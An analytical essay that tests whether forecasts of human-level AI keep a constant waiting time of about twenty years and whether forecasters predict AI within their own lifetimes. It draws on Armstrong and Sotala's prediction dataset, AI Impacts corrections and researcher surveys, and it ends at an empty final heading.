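# Is human-level AI always twenty years away? Testing whether a constant waiting time can be a coherent forecast

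## The claim that human-level AI is always about twenty years away

Human-level AI is a machine that can do people's intellectual work about as well as they can. Researchers have been predicting its arrival since the 1950s, and for nearly as long, critics have complained about the predictions. Their usual complaint is that the predicted date is always some 15 to 25 years away. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in his book *Superintelligence* that "twenty years is the sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change". *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online study guide to the book, mentions this remark. A related claim, the Maes–Garreau law, is that people predict that technologies they welcome will arrive in the last years of their own lives.

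Suppose three forecasters, speaking in 1965, 1990 and 2010, each said that human-level AI was about twenty years away. Their predicted dates are 1985, 2010 and 2030, so at most one of them can be right. The others may still have reasoned well from the evidence they had, and a forecaster who means "an even chance within twenty years" should expect twenty years to pass without human-level AI half the time. We therefore need to find out whether people really have kept giving the same answer, and whether a sensible person could.

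### What the early forecasters predicted

The mathematician Alan Turing made the first well-known forecast, which looked more than twenty years ahead. Turing (1950) described an imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He believed that "in about fifty years' time" a computer would play it so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, read this as a 30 per cent pass rate by 2000. Fooling 30 per cent of interrogators for five minutes is much easier than doing people's intellectual work.

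Forecasts of about twenty years appeared at the end of the 1950s. In 1959 the mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 13 to 30 years, provided that anyone built one within a century. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Later writers often date Simon's prediction to 1965. Both passages are in Muehlhauser (2016), a review of past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project. Luke Muehlhauser tracked down the original texts of many early predictions to read them in context.

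In 1962, Good guessed that an "explosive development in science" would come in 1978, once machines could design better machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, though Muehlhauser dates it to 1965), he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than any human at every intellectual activity, within the twentieth century. By 1970 his date was "c. 1994 ± 10".

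Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, was vaguer. In 1961 he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 and lived another 55 years, until 2016. In 1967 he was convinced that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) forecast that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years". He said he would be surprised if such an intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

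| Year | Forecaster | Event | Predicted date | Waiting time in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Turing | Success in a five-minute imitation game | about 2000 | about 50 |
| 1959 | Good | "Really useful artificial brain" | about 1979 | 20 (13 to 30) |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines capable of any human work | by 1980 | up to 20 |
| 1962 | Good | Explosive growth of science | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | Good | Ultraintelligent machine | more likely than not by 2000 | up to 35 |
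| 1967 | Minsky | AI "substantially solved" | within a generation | perhaps 25 to 30 |
| 1970 | Good | Ultraintelligent machine | about 1994 | 24 (14 to 34) |
| 1993 | Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | 12 to 37 |

Only one row is a plain "about twenty years". Simon's "within twenty years" and Good's "within the twentieth century" are upper limits, so a reader who wants a central estimate has to guess how much sooner each forecaster thought the event might happen. The forecasts also concern different events, but this matters less for Good and Vinge, whose dates for superhuman machines are close to their dates for human-level ones. Good reckoned that going from a machine with a baby's intelligence to one on Newton's level would add only a small percentage to the cost, and Vinge had little doubt that superhuman machines would follow shortly after human-equivalent ones.

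### How optimistic were they?

Some famous early predictions support the claim less than their reputation suggests. Muehlhauser places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973 and accepts that some of the earliest researchers thought a couple of decades might be enough. But he found that later writers commonly exaggerate the hype in the best-known quotations. Simon's sentence is an example. In the same passage, Simon said that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as flexible manual work in rough surroundings, face-to-face service and some kinds of problem solving. He was forecasting who would do which jobs in 1980, and it isn't clear that he had human-level AI in mind.

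The most extravagant quotation may not be genuine. In a *Life* magazine article, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach's other errors make the quotation less credible. He misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, called Turing "Ronald", and claimed the robot could roam the moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky recalled much later that he had shared the view of his colleague John McCarthy, who put the wait at "four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that range before 1981, so Minsky's view in 1970 remains uncertain.

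Others at the time were sceptical. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. The best evidence about ordinary researchers is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27 per cent chose 20 years or less, 32 per cent chose 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent chose more than 50. The median answer was therefore between 20 and 50 years, and nearly three in four respondents expected it to take more than 20. Simon's line is better remembered than the survey, which makes the early record look more uniform than it was.

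### The terms needed to judge a repeated answer

A *predicted date* is a calendar year, and a *waiting time* is that year minus the year of the forecast. Vinge saw how easily people confuse the two. He mentioned the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years, which is now sometimes known as Platt's law. To avoid what he called "a relative-time ambiguity", Vinge then gave his range in calendar years. That range ends in 2030, so no one can keep repeating it indefinitely as they can with "thirty years".

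The *date slip* is how far the predicted date moves per calendar year. It is 0 for a forecaster who sticks to a date and 1 for a forecaster whose waiting time never changes. If the date comes forward, the slip is negative. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, the AI researcher Shane Legg predicted 2028 in 2009 and still agreed with that in 2012. His date slip was 0, and his waiting time shrank from 19 years to 16. Good's central date went from 1979 to 1994 between 1959 and 1970, which is 15 years in 11, or a slip of about 1.4. (Some of that may come from his having moved to a more ambitious machine.)

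A forecast given as a single number of years can also leave unclear whether that number is a median or a mean. Suppose a forecaster thinks waits of 10, 20 and 90 years are equally likely. The *median* waiting time, by which the chance of arrival reaches one half, is 20 years. The *mean*, or *expected waiting time*, is the probability-weighted average, here 40 years. If the longest possible wait is 300 years instead of 90, the mean rises to 110 years and the median stays at 20. If the forecaster gives any chance to "never", the mean is infinite, which is one reason to add a condition like Good's "if it is done during the next 100 years".

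The *hazard rate* is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened before. If you roll a die once a year until you get a six, the hazard rate is one in six every year, and the expected wait is always six years, however many rolls have failed. If you instead turn over one card a year from a shuffled pack of six that contains one ace, the hazard rate for drawing the ace starts at one in six but rises to one in five after the first miss, then one in four, and the sixth card is certain to be the ace if the first five weren't. The expected wait shrinks from three and a half years at the start to three after the first miss.

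Whether human-level AI is more like the die or the cards depends partly on the *prior*, the probability distribution over arrival dates that a forecaster holds before considering the evidence. After the same uneventful year, the person with the die correctly repeats the old estimate of the waiting time, while the person with the cards correctly shortens it. So a forecaster can repeat an estimate without making a mistake, though nothing so far shows that the die is a good model of AI research.

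Forecasts are *coherent* if they obey the rules of probability, both individually and in how today's forecast relates to the ones the forecaster expects to make later. Suppose a researcher's mean predicted date is 2050, and an important experiment with even odds of success will finish next year. If she will say 2040 after a success and 2060 after a failure, those dates average to 2050, so her current forecast is coherent. If she already knows that she will say 2050 after a success and 2060 after a failure, she should say 2055 today. A sequence of forecasts is a *martingale* if the expected next value, given what is known now, equals the present value. Coherent forecasts of the mean date or of the probability of arrival by a given year have this property, but medians need not satisfy it exactly.

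The average must cover all possible futures, including those in which human-level AI arrives before the next forecast. People easily forget this because they only keep asking "how long now?" in the futures where it hasn't arrived. A date that has slipped is therefore weak evidence of incoherence. It would be much stronger evidence if the forecaster could have predicted that the date would slip on average, with early arrivals included.

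### Three meanings of "always twenty years"

People who make the complaint run together three different situations, and the sections that follow judge each of them.

In one version of the claim, a single person keeps giving the same answer. Coherence applies most directly here, because one person has to reconcile their current view with what they thought ten years ago and what they have learned since. Among the early forecasters, Good comes closest, with waits of 20, 16 and 24 years in 1959, 1962 and 1970. But three guesses about somewhat different machines are too few to show much of a pattern, and some people do keep to a date, as Legg has with 2028.

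In another, different people give roughly the same answer at different times. In 1960, Simon allowed at most twenty years. On the AI Impacts list, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that it would happen in 2029, 24 years later, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton gave even odds in 2015 that it would happen by 2040, 25 years later. None of them contradicted himself, because each forecast came from a different person. The same list also contains Peter Voss, who in 2007 expected success in under ten years, and David Waltz, whose 1988 analysis pointed to about 2037, almost fifty years later. Anyone could pick out only the forecasts of about twenty years from a list like this, so a fair test needs a whole collection, such as the 95 predictions that researchers later analysed.

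There is still some sign of the pattern. In a companion study of AI timelines, Muehlhauser (2016) looked at a chart of published predictions and surveys by Katja Grace of AI Impacts and judged that the median forecast had moved out by about one year per calendar year. That is a date slip near 1, though he estimated it by eye. Such a chart can also underrepresent pessimists. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* points out that people seldom write books about how an exciting thing will not happen for a long while. If pessimists drop out of a group, its average forecast can stay steady even while individual opinions change a great deal.

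In the remaining case, someone reruns a survey or a model. A repeated survey can keep the same wording and the same way of choosing respondents, so a constant answer is harder to attribute to who happened to speak up. Such surveys were scarce for decades. In 2016, Muehlhauser was still recommending that someone repeat a poll of the hundred most-cited AI scientists every three or five years. With a model, the result of a rerun depends on what its builders assumed. If they extend a trend in computing power to a fixed threshold, they will get the same calendar year each time as long as the trend holds, and the waiting time will shrink. In 2013, Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen instead estimated a median wait of about 60 years from the roughly 60 years that the field had already lasted. The same reasoning ten years later would give about 70 if nothing else had changed.

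## Collecting past predictions and checking whether the waiting time is constant

Researchers test the claim by turning each prediction in a collection into a waiting time and comparing the waiting times from different periods.

The best-known attempt is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature for them on behalf of the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). They found 257 predictions about AI, going back to the 1950s. Many, such as the claim that computers can't think because they don't have bodies, had no date. The other 95 yielded a date for AI with roughly human cognitive abilities.

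### Turning a statement into a date

Very few of the 95 predictions gave a year with a probability, such as "a 50 per cent chance by 2040", so Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single year. If the forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint, rounded down. If they gave a year with a 50 per cent chance, he used that year, and for a poll of experts he used the median answer. Some forecasters had predicted AI a little below human level or well above it, and he left their dates unadjusted because the two kinds were about equally common.

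Phrases like "within thirty years" were hard to classify because they might mean a range or an end date, so Armstrong read extracts of the texts and judged each case. These judgements matter a good deal for the claim about twenty years, because a prediction read as a range is recorded as its midpoint. Simon's "within twenty years" then becomes a waiting time of only 10 years, Good's "within the twentieth century" becomes 17, and any prediction of "within forty years" becomes twenty.

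When Armstrong released the spreadsheet in *AI timeline prediction data* (2012), he encouraged readers to work out their own dates from a copy without his estimates, and to set their criteria in advance. He also pointed out that one entry was his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, a date he no longer stood by.

### The surplus at 16 to 25 years

Armstrong and Sotala sorted the predictions into 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts. The waiting time was 16 to 25 years in 21 (34 per cent) of the expert predictions and 13 (39 per cent) of the non-expert predictions, or 34 (36 per cent) of all 95.

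Whether 36 per cent is a lot depends on how many predictions would fall at 16 to 25 years if people had no favourite number. One reasonable baseline is a lognormal curve, which climbs quickly from zero, peaks and then trails off into a long tail. Its shape can be set using the median waiting time, which is about 30 years in a later, edited version of the data, and the twelve predictions of more than 75 years that Armstrong counted in his first write-up, *AI timeline predictions* (2012). The curve that fits both figures puts 22 per cent of predictions in the window, or about 21 of the 95. An exponential curve, which is highest at zero and falls steadily, puts 16 per cent there if it has the same share of predictions above 75 years, and no more than 19 per cent whatever its mean.

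So the window has a surplus of at least 13 predictions. If the 95 predictions were independent draws from the lognormal curve, 34 or more would land in the window only about once in a thousand tries. But they weren't independent, because some people appear several times. Armstrong also chose the window after seeing the data. He set out to check the stereotype of 20 to 30 years, which didn't quite fit, and noticed that 15 to 25 did. In their paper, he and Sotala call the expert count only "weak evidence" of a preference for that range.

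A more basic problem is that a cluster of waiting times near twenty years may not come from a constant waiting time. Forecasters made most of these predictions within about twenty years of one another, and a date that was popular in those years would produce the same cluster. A prediction of 2029, such as Kurzweil's, falls in the 16-to-25-year window if made in any year from 2004 to 2013. Legg predicted 2028 in both 2009 and 2012, and would count twice in favour of "always twenty years".

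One reader of Armstrong's post redrew his chart with diagonal lines for the predicted dates. The reader thought the early predictions clustered around 2000 and many of the later ones in the 2020s and 2030s. Another reader replied that with so few points, clusters found this way were unlikely to be reliable. This objection is fair, but it also applies to clusters of waiting times.

### The mislabelled expert column

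Armstrong and Sotala drew their most quoted conclusion from the split between experts and non-experts. The two groups' histograms looked almost identical, which suggested that experts were guessing the same way as everyone else. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the split was a mistake, and both men agreed.

The public spreadsheet has no column for whether a person is an expert. It has eight columns for how the person arrived at the prediction, such as by a causal model or a philosophical argument, and one is "expert authority". This label seems to cover experts who gave no reason beyond their own intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts told them. It applies to exactly 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts in the paper. Grace therefore concluded that the "non-experts" included any expert who had given an argument.

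Five people, including Good and Kurzweil, appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. The comparison counted Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of general AI, as a non-expert and Brad Darrach, the journalist behind the disputed Minsky quotation, as an expert. Grace thought that only about ten of the 95 entries were obviously misclassified, so the column is related to expertise, but too loosely to support a finding about experts.

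The correction removes the evidence that researchers and amateurs tend to place human-level AI the same number of years away. It doesn't change the total of 34 out of 95, which doesn't depend on the column, or how widely the predictions disagree, with gaps of fifty years being common. Two years before Grace's post, Armstrong and colleagues wrote in an academic journal that expert judgement on AI timelines was poor. That claim now has to rest on other grounds, such as the disagreement and the lack of feedback.

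### The edited dataset

Grace's group, AI Impacts, had also cleaned up the list, reducing it from 95 predictions to 65. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the editors removed duplicates, summaries of large surveys, entries that weren't about general AI, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. They also removed some data collected in a biased way and added a few predictions that the original search had missed.

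They then replaced Armstrong's single date with two: the earliest year by which the statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not to exist, and the latest year by which it implies the opposite. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both, while "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the second. This coding no longer converts "within about 100 years" into 50 years. But it records someone who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 as predicting 3000, even if they expect it much sooner. The median of the "more likely than not" dates was 2037, compared with 2030 under Armstrong's rule.

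After Grace found the error, Armstrong recounted the edited data using these dates. In this count, 36 per cent of predictions put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, and 22 per cent put it more than 75 years away. He still saw a clear tendency to predict 10 to 25 years. But the original data had the same 36 per cent share in a ten-year window, and the new window is fifteen years wide. Fitting the same two baseline curves to the edited data gives a much smaller surplus.

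| Data | Window | Exponential baseline | Lognormal baseline | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 95 predictions | 16 to 25 years | 16% | 22% | 36% |
| Edited data | 10 to 25 years | 21% | 26% | 36% |

Armstrong's percentages are consistent with 58 usable predictions, 21 of them in the window. The lognormal curve would put 15 there, and chance alone would produce 21 or more about one time in twenty. The excess is suggestive at best, especially because Armstrong again chose the window after seeing the data.

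### Comparing predictions from different periods

To test whether the waiting time has stayed the same, AI Impacts calculated the correlation between the year of a prediction and its waiting time, and got 0.13. The correlation, which can range from −1 to 1, should be close to 0 if waiting times are constant apart from random scatter, and negative if people keep predicting the same date as it gets closer. So 0.13 fits a waiting time that is constant or perhaps growing slightly.

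This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a few very distant dates can hide a trend. Suppose the predicted dates are scattered around one fixed year with a standard deviation of 100 years, and the years in which people made the predictions have a standard deviation of 15. The correlation between the waiting time and the year of the prediction would be only about −0.15. In a sample of about 60, chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.13 in either direction. The result counts against a fixed date but doesn't quite rule one out.

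AI Impacts also compared the distribution of waiting times in predictions made before 2000 with the distribution in later ones. For any number of years, such as 20 or 40, the shares of the two groups that predicted AI within that time differed by no more than about 15 percentage points, which could easily happen by chance. But the comparison involves only about 18 predictions from before 2000 and 41 from later. With groups that small, the gap would have to reach about 38 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, so quite large changes in opinion could go unnoticed.

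One difference was that all six predictions from before 1980 had waiting times below the overall median of 30 years. The probability of this happening by chance is one in 64, or 1.6 per cent. The earliest forecasters in the set therefore seem to have expected a shorter wait than later ones did, which doesn't fit a constant waiting time.

Even this may have more to do with how people expressed their doubts. Armstrong noticed that before the 1990s nobody in the original set gave a waiting time of more than fifty years. Early sceptics tended to say that AI was impossible, which gives no date to enter in the table. Later sceptics were more willing to say "in a century or two". If some early sceptics had said the same, the early waiting times would have looked longer.

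### Why failed predictions make a bad sample

Armstrong and Sotala gave another argument that modern forecasters were repeating old mistakes. They compared the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed with the rest and found an "uncanny similarity" in their waiting times. Since the old predictions were wrong, they reasoned, recent ones probably suffer from the same biases.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains the problem with this. A prediction can only fail once its date has passed, so predictions of a short wait fail first. The invented example below shows how large the effect can be. In each of four years, ten people predict human-level AI in 10 years, ten in 25 years and ten in 45 years, so opinion never changes. Someone then checks the results in 2012.

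| Year of prediction | "10 years" | "25 years" | "45 years" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | due 1980, failed | due 1995, failed | due 2015, still open |
| 1980 | due 1990, failed | due 2005, failed | due 2025, still open |
| 1990 | due 2000, failed | due 2015, still open | due 2035, still open |
| 2000 | due 2010, failed | due 2025, still open | due 2045, still open |
| All 120 predictions | 40 (33%) | 40 (33%) | 40 (33%) |
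| The 60 failures | 40 (67%) | 20 (33%) | 0 (0%) |

Ten-year predictions make up two thirds of the failures but only a third of all the predictions. No 45-year prediction has failed, for reasons unrelated to how good those predictions were. So when opinion stays constant, the failed predictions aren't representative of the whole set.

The two can look alike only if opinion changes. In the example, 120 more people would have to say "10 years" in 2012, with nobody giving a longer answer, to bring the ten-year share of the whole set up to two thirds. AI Impacts therefore took the similarity as a sign that older and newer predictions differ, the opposite of Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion. The bias matters in this dataset because the predicted waits and the time between the old and new predictions are both around twenty years. It would hardly matter if the waits were short compared with that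 gap.

I would be wrong to read much into the similarity in either direction, since 15 predictions can resemble almost any histogram.

### Volunteered predictions and surveys

Nearly every prediction in the dataset is there because someone chose to make it publicly. Pessimists' reluctance to write books is one reason such predictions should lean early, and AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives others. For example, people who expect AI soon have more reason to worry and talk about it.

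The way researchers collect predictions can also skew the data. Kurzweil publicly bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The original dataset included Kurzweil's side as a prediction but left out Kapor's. It also had several entries of exactly 70 years, from a group whose options were apparently "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". Whoever compiled the entries kept only the first answer, so the 70-year figure reflects the options offered more than the respondents' own estimates.

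Surveys avoid much of this problem because people without exciting opinions still answer them. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people. AI researchers whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 gave a median date of 2062, compared with 2051 in AI researchers' public statements. A survey by William Bainbridge had a median of 2085, compared with 2062 for similar statements. But researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which aims to build a machine with broad human-like abilities, gave Kruel a median of 2031, two years earlier than in their public statements. Three of the other surveys fell within the range of the statements they were compared with.

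Overall, the dates given in surveys were later than those in public statements by roughly a decade or less. The matching was rough, and the true gap may be bigger. Survey respondents often give the year by which they think AI is as likely as not to have arrived, while people speaking publicly may mention a later year that they happened to be discussing.

For the early period there is only the 1972 poll of computer scientists, which Donald Michie published in 1973. Sotala (2013), in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, lists 63 answers from the 67 people polled: none for 5 years, one for 10 years, 16 for 20 years, 20 for 50 years and 26 for more than 50 years. Sotala grouped the public predictions into the same five categories and found them clearly more optimistic than the poll.

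The median answer in Michie's 1972 poll was 50 years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, noted that most later surveys had given 30 to 40 years, so researchers in 1972 were not wildly optimistic by later standards. She concluded that AI researchers apparently hadn't just said "twenty years" every year since the field began. Michie's poll deserves some weight because its 63 respondents far outnumber the eleven other pre-1980 predictions in the original dataset. Armstrong's rule for polls reduces all 63 answers to a single date. The poll also seems to appear in the dataset a second time under other names.

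The poll's weakness is the gap between its options. Someone who expected AI in 35 years had to pick 20 or 50, and Grace suspected that many such people rounded up. We can't tell from the poll whether they did. If so, the real median could have been 35 years, about the same as in the later surveys, and the waiting time would have been roughly constant. If they meant 50, the waiting time had become shorter.

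### Who says "about twenty years"?

Muehlhauser estimated by eye that the date slip was near 1 and noted that the median forecast had stayed between 10 and 50 years ahead. That band is so wide that the median could have gone from 15 years to 45 without leaving it. He also found that about 70 per cent of the individual forecasts came from three sets of people: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and Kruel's interviewees. Comparing early forecasts with late ones therefore largely means comparing different groups of people.

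It helps to separate the groups. The table combines Armstrong's recount with the median "more likely than not" dates from AI Impacts.

| Group | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away | Median date, predictions before 2000 | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | no predictions | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 1988 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 | 2030 |
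| Others | 13% | 50% | 2036 | 2101 |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% | 2024 | 2042 |

AGI researchers and futurists account for the whole surplus of predictions at 10 to 25 years. Among other AI researchers, 27 per cent of predictions fall in this range, almost exactly the share the lognormal baseline predicts. But the samples are small. The percentages are consistent with 7 of 13 AGI researchers and 6 of 22 other AI researchers, and if both groups were equally likely to predict a wait in this range, chance would produce a gap this large in this direction about one time in nine. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* adds that people who are optimistic about AGI are more likely to go into the field, so their shorter waiting times may not reflect better information.

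The median dates make the claim look even weaker. The futurists' median date hardly moved, from 2031 to 2030, so as a group they had a date slip of about zero. They seem to have favoured a date that happened to be about twenty years away when many of them were writing, though this rests on eight early predictions and six later ones. The other AI researchers pushed their median date back by 63 years. Even if their typical early and late predictions were made fifty years apart, that is a slip of about 1.3, so their waiting time grew. Their predictions fit the complaint that the date keeps receding, but they did not especially favour twenty years.

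Of the remaining groups, AGI researchers are the most likely to have kept predicting human-level AI in twenty years, but the dataset has no predictions from them before 2000. Their median prediction was 2033, about twenty years away when Armstrong and Sotala were writing. We need their predictions from the 2020s to tell whether they stuck to the date or to the twenty-year wait.

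## Checking whether people predict AI within their own lifetimes

A forecaster's age may influence the date they predict. People who hope that a technology will save them from dying may expect it to arrive just in time. This suspicion led to the Maes–Garreau law, and testing the law requires the forecasters' ages as well as their predictions.

### Where the law came from

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers, which is now usually called uploading. Marvin Minsky, also at MIT, described a similar hope in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, where he expected people to replace their brains entirely and gain "the option of immortality".

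In 1993 Maes gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea" at Ars Electronica in Linz, Austria. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, her former postdoctoral supervisor, was there. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013), he recalled that she had gathered as many public predictions of uploading as she could find. She then compared each predicted date with the year the predictor would turn seventy, and according to Brooks, they matched in every case.

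Kevin Kelly reported in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007) that Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data, so nobody can check her finding. The Ars Electronica festival archive lists a text by her from the year of the talk, but its title is "Building Artificial Creatures". We don't know how many people she counted, how close the matches were, or whether she missed people who expected uploading to take centuries.

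Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named the law and took the other half of the name from the journalist Joel Garreau. Garreau wrote about believers in the Singularity, the point at which superhuman AI makes the future impossible to imagine. He suggested that people tend to expect any technology that looks achievable to arrive within their own lifespan, whether or not it involves uploading. Kelly defined the Maes–Garreau point as the latest date on which a prediction can come true while the person making it is still alive. His law was that "most favorable predictions about future technology" will fall on or before that date.

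### The strong version and the weak version

The claim became much weaker between Maes's talk and Kelly's essay. In the strong version, which Maes presented, the predicted date falls at the end of the forecaster's life. In Kelly's weak version, the date can fall at any point in the forecaster's life. If a thirty-year-old predicts human-level AI in ten years, the prediction fits the weak version but is about forty years too early for the strong one.

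Kelly tested his version on a list of Singularity predictions he and a researcher had compiled. In half of the cases, the predictor would live to see the Singularity if he lived to 100. But half isn't "most", and 100 is a generous lifespan. In the edited dataset from the previous section, the median waiting time was about 30 years, and anyone under 70 will turn 100 more than 30 years from now. Even if the forecasters had never considered their own deaths, at least half would probably have passed this test.

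Readers also complained about the dates on Kelly's list, which he gave without references. He listed Nick Bostrom under 2004, although Bostrom had spread his probability over all of the 21st century and beyond. He listed the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky under 2005, the early end of a range that Yudkowsky remembered as 2005 to 2020. Minsky's date was 2070, though he had also said "5 to 500" years. Turing and Good were missing, perhaps because they never used the word "Singularity".

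Not all of these errors make the law look better supported. Yudkowsky was young at the time, so the dates at both ends of his range would satisfy the weak version of the law but not the strong one. But a list with such unreliable dates can't show whether predictions cluster around the predictor's year of death.

### Comparing predicted dates with life expectancy

Kaj Sotala made a better attempt with the dataset that he and Armstrong were studying. For 65 of its predictions, he either knew the forecaster's age or could tell that the forecaster would be dead by the predicted date. Assuming that everyone would live to 80, he counted 31 predictions that put human-level AI before the forecaster's death and 34 that put it after. Armstrong added this count to *AI timeline predictions*. When Sotala kept only each person's earliest prediction, the split was 19 before and 27 after. Neither count supports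 Kelly's claim of "most", though the first comes close.

We would also expect an even split if age had no influence, because a fifty-year-old has thirty years left until 80 and the median waiting time is about thirty years. Sotala found that younger people were more likely to predict AI within their lifetimes. This makes sense if people of all ages expect similar waits, since the young have more time left.

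To test the strong version, Sotala calculated how many years each predicted date fell before or after the forecaster's expected death. He could do this for 37 people, using one prediction from each. For anyone over 80, Sotala used their current age as their life expectancy.

| Predicted date of human-level AI | Number of people |
|---|---|
| More than 30 years before expected death | 3 |
| 6 to 30 years before | 12 |
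| Within 5 years either way | 6 |
| 6 to 30 years after | 7 |
| More than 30 years after | 9 |

The middle row covers far fewer years than its neighbours, so it should contain fewer people. Per year, it has roughly as many people as the row above it, about one for every two years. The strong version implies a sharp peak there, and Sotala's figures don't have one. Only 6 of the 37 people (16 per cent) named a date within five years of their expected death.

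In their 2012 paper, Armstrong and Sotala repeated the test with 55 predictions. This time 12 of the predicted dates, or 22 per cent, were within five years of the forecaster's expected death, and the researchers concluded that the evidence didn't support the law.

To judge the 22 per cent, we need to know how many predictions would fall that close by chance. Armstrong and Sotala's chart covered thirty years on either side of the expected death. If dates were spread evenly over those sixty years, a ten-year window would contain 17 per cent of them, or about 9 of 55. Chance alone would put at least 12 of the 55 (22 per cent) in the window about one time in five.

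This comparison is slightly biased against the law, because the 55 predictions include some that were too far out to appear on the chart. The lognormal curve from the previous section avoids this problem because it covers waiting times of any length. A fifty-year-old who drew a waiting time from that curve would again have a 17 per cent chance of predicting a date within five years of turning 80. The chance would be 10 per cent at age 35 and 22 per cent at age 60. So a group of forecasters in their fifties could come close to 22 per cent without any of them considering when they would die.

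The 55 predictions probably aren't independent either, because Armstrong and Sotala don't mention removing repeat predictions by the same person. Someone who keeps predicting that AI will arrive near the end of his life can appear to confirm the law several times.

Still, a sample of this size could easily miss a weaker effect. Suppose one forecaster in ten really does time AI to the end of their life, and the others land in the window 17 per cent of the time by chance. The true share is then 25 per cent. A sample of 55 would need at least 15 hits to make chance an unlikely explanation (less than one time in twenty), and it would reach that number only about two times in five. If one forecaster in five timed AI this way, the sample would reach 15 hits about six times in seven. Armstrong and Sotala's result therefore rules out anything like the perfect match that Brooks remembered, but it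 doesn't rule out a minority who follow the law.

### Do older people expect AI sooner?

Another way to test the strong version is to compare people of different ages. If everyone named the year they expected to die, the waiting time would fall by one year for each year of age, and the correlation between age and waiting time would be close to −1. If everyone said "twenty years" whatever their age, there would be no correlation.

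In the edited dataset, AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017. Older people expected AI very slightly sooner, but the relationship is effectively zero. Random scatter would weaken the correlation even if the law were true. Sotala's 37 gaps between predicted date and expected death have a standard deviation of about 44 years. If people's predictions were scattered that widely around the year of their death, and their ages had a standard deviation of 15 years, the correlation would be about −0.32. Chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.12 in a sample of 65, so −0.017 would be surprising if the law were true.

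As with the earlier test for a trend over time, though, a few extremely distant dates could hide the effect.

Surveys of AI researchers have larger samples, and they don't depend on who chose to make a public prediction. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers. Respondents estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a more demanding standard than human-level AI. Years since starting a PhD, a rough guide to age, didn't predict their answers. More senior researchers gave slightly longer waits, the opposite of what the strong version requires. But a difference at least that large would occur by chance nearly half the time.

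However, the median respondent had been in the field for only six years, so few were likely to be near the end of their lives. Under the strong version, a forty-year-old should predict a wait of 40 years and a thirty-year-old a wait of 50. That ten-year gap would be hard to detect among much larger disagreements. The combined forecast was 30 years for respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia and 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America.

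In a similar 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers who had finished their first degree longer ago gave slightly shorter waits. This time the difference was in the direction the law requires, but again it was small enough to be due to chance. The wording of the question mattered much more. Respondents asked to name the year in which the probability would reach a given level expected a wait about 43 per cent shorter than those asked to give the probability for a given year.

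More recent predictions don't help much in testing the weak version. jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions* collects public statements made that year, and most of its dates for very capable AI fall between 2026 and 2035. Such dates fit the weak version for almost anyone who expects to live another ten years. For a forty-year-old, they miss the strong version's prediction by decades. One reader wondered, based only on an impression, whether older researchers on the list tended to give later dates, which would be the opposite of what the strong version predicts.

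### How a crowd can say "22 years" forever

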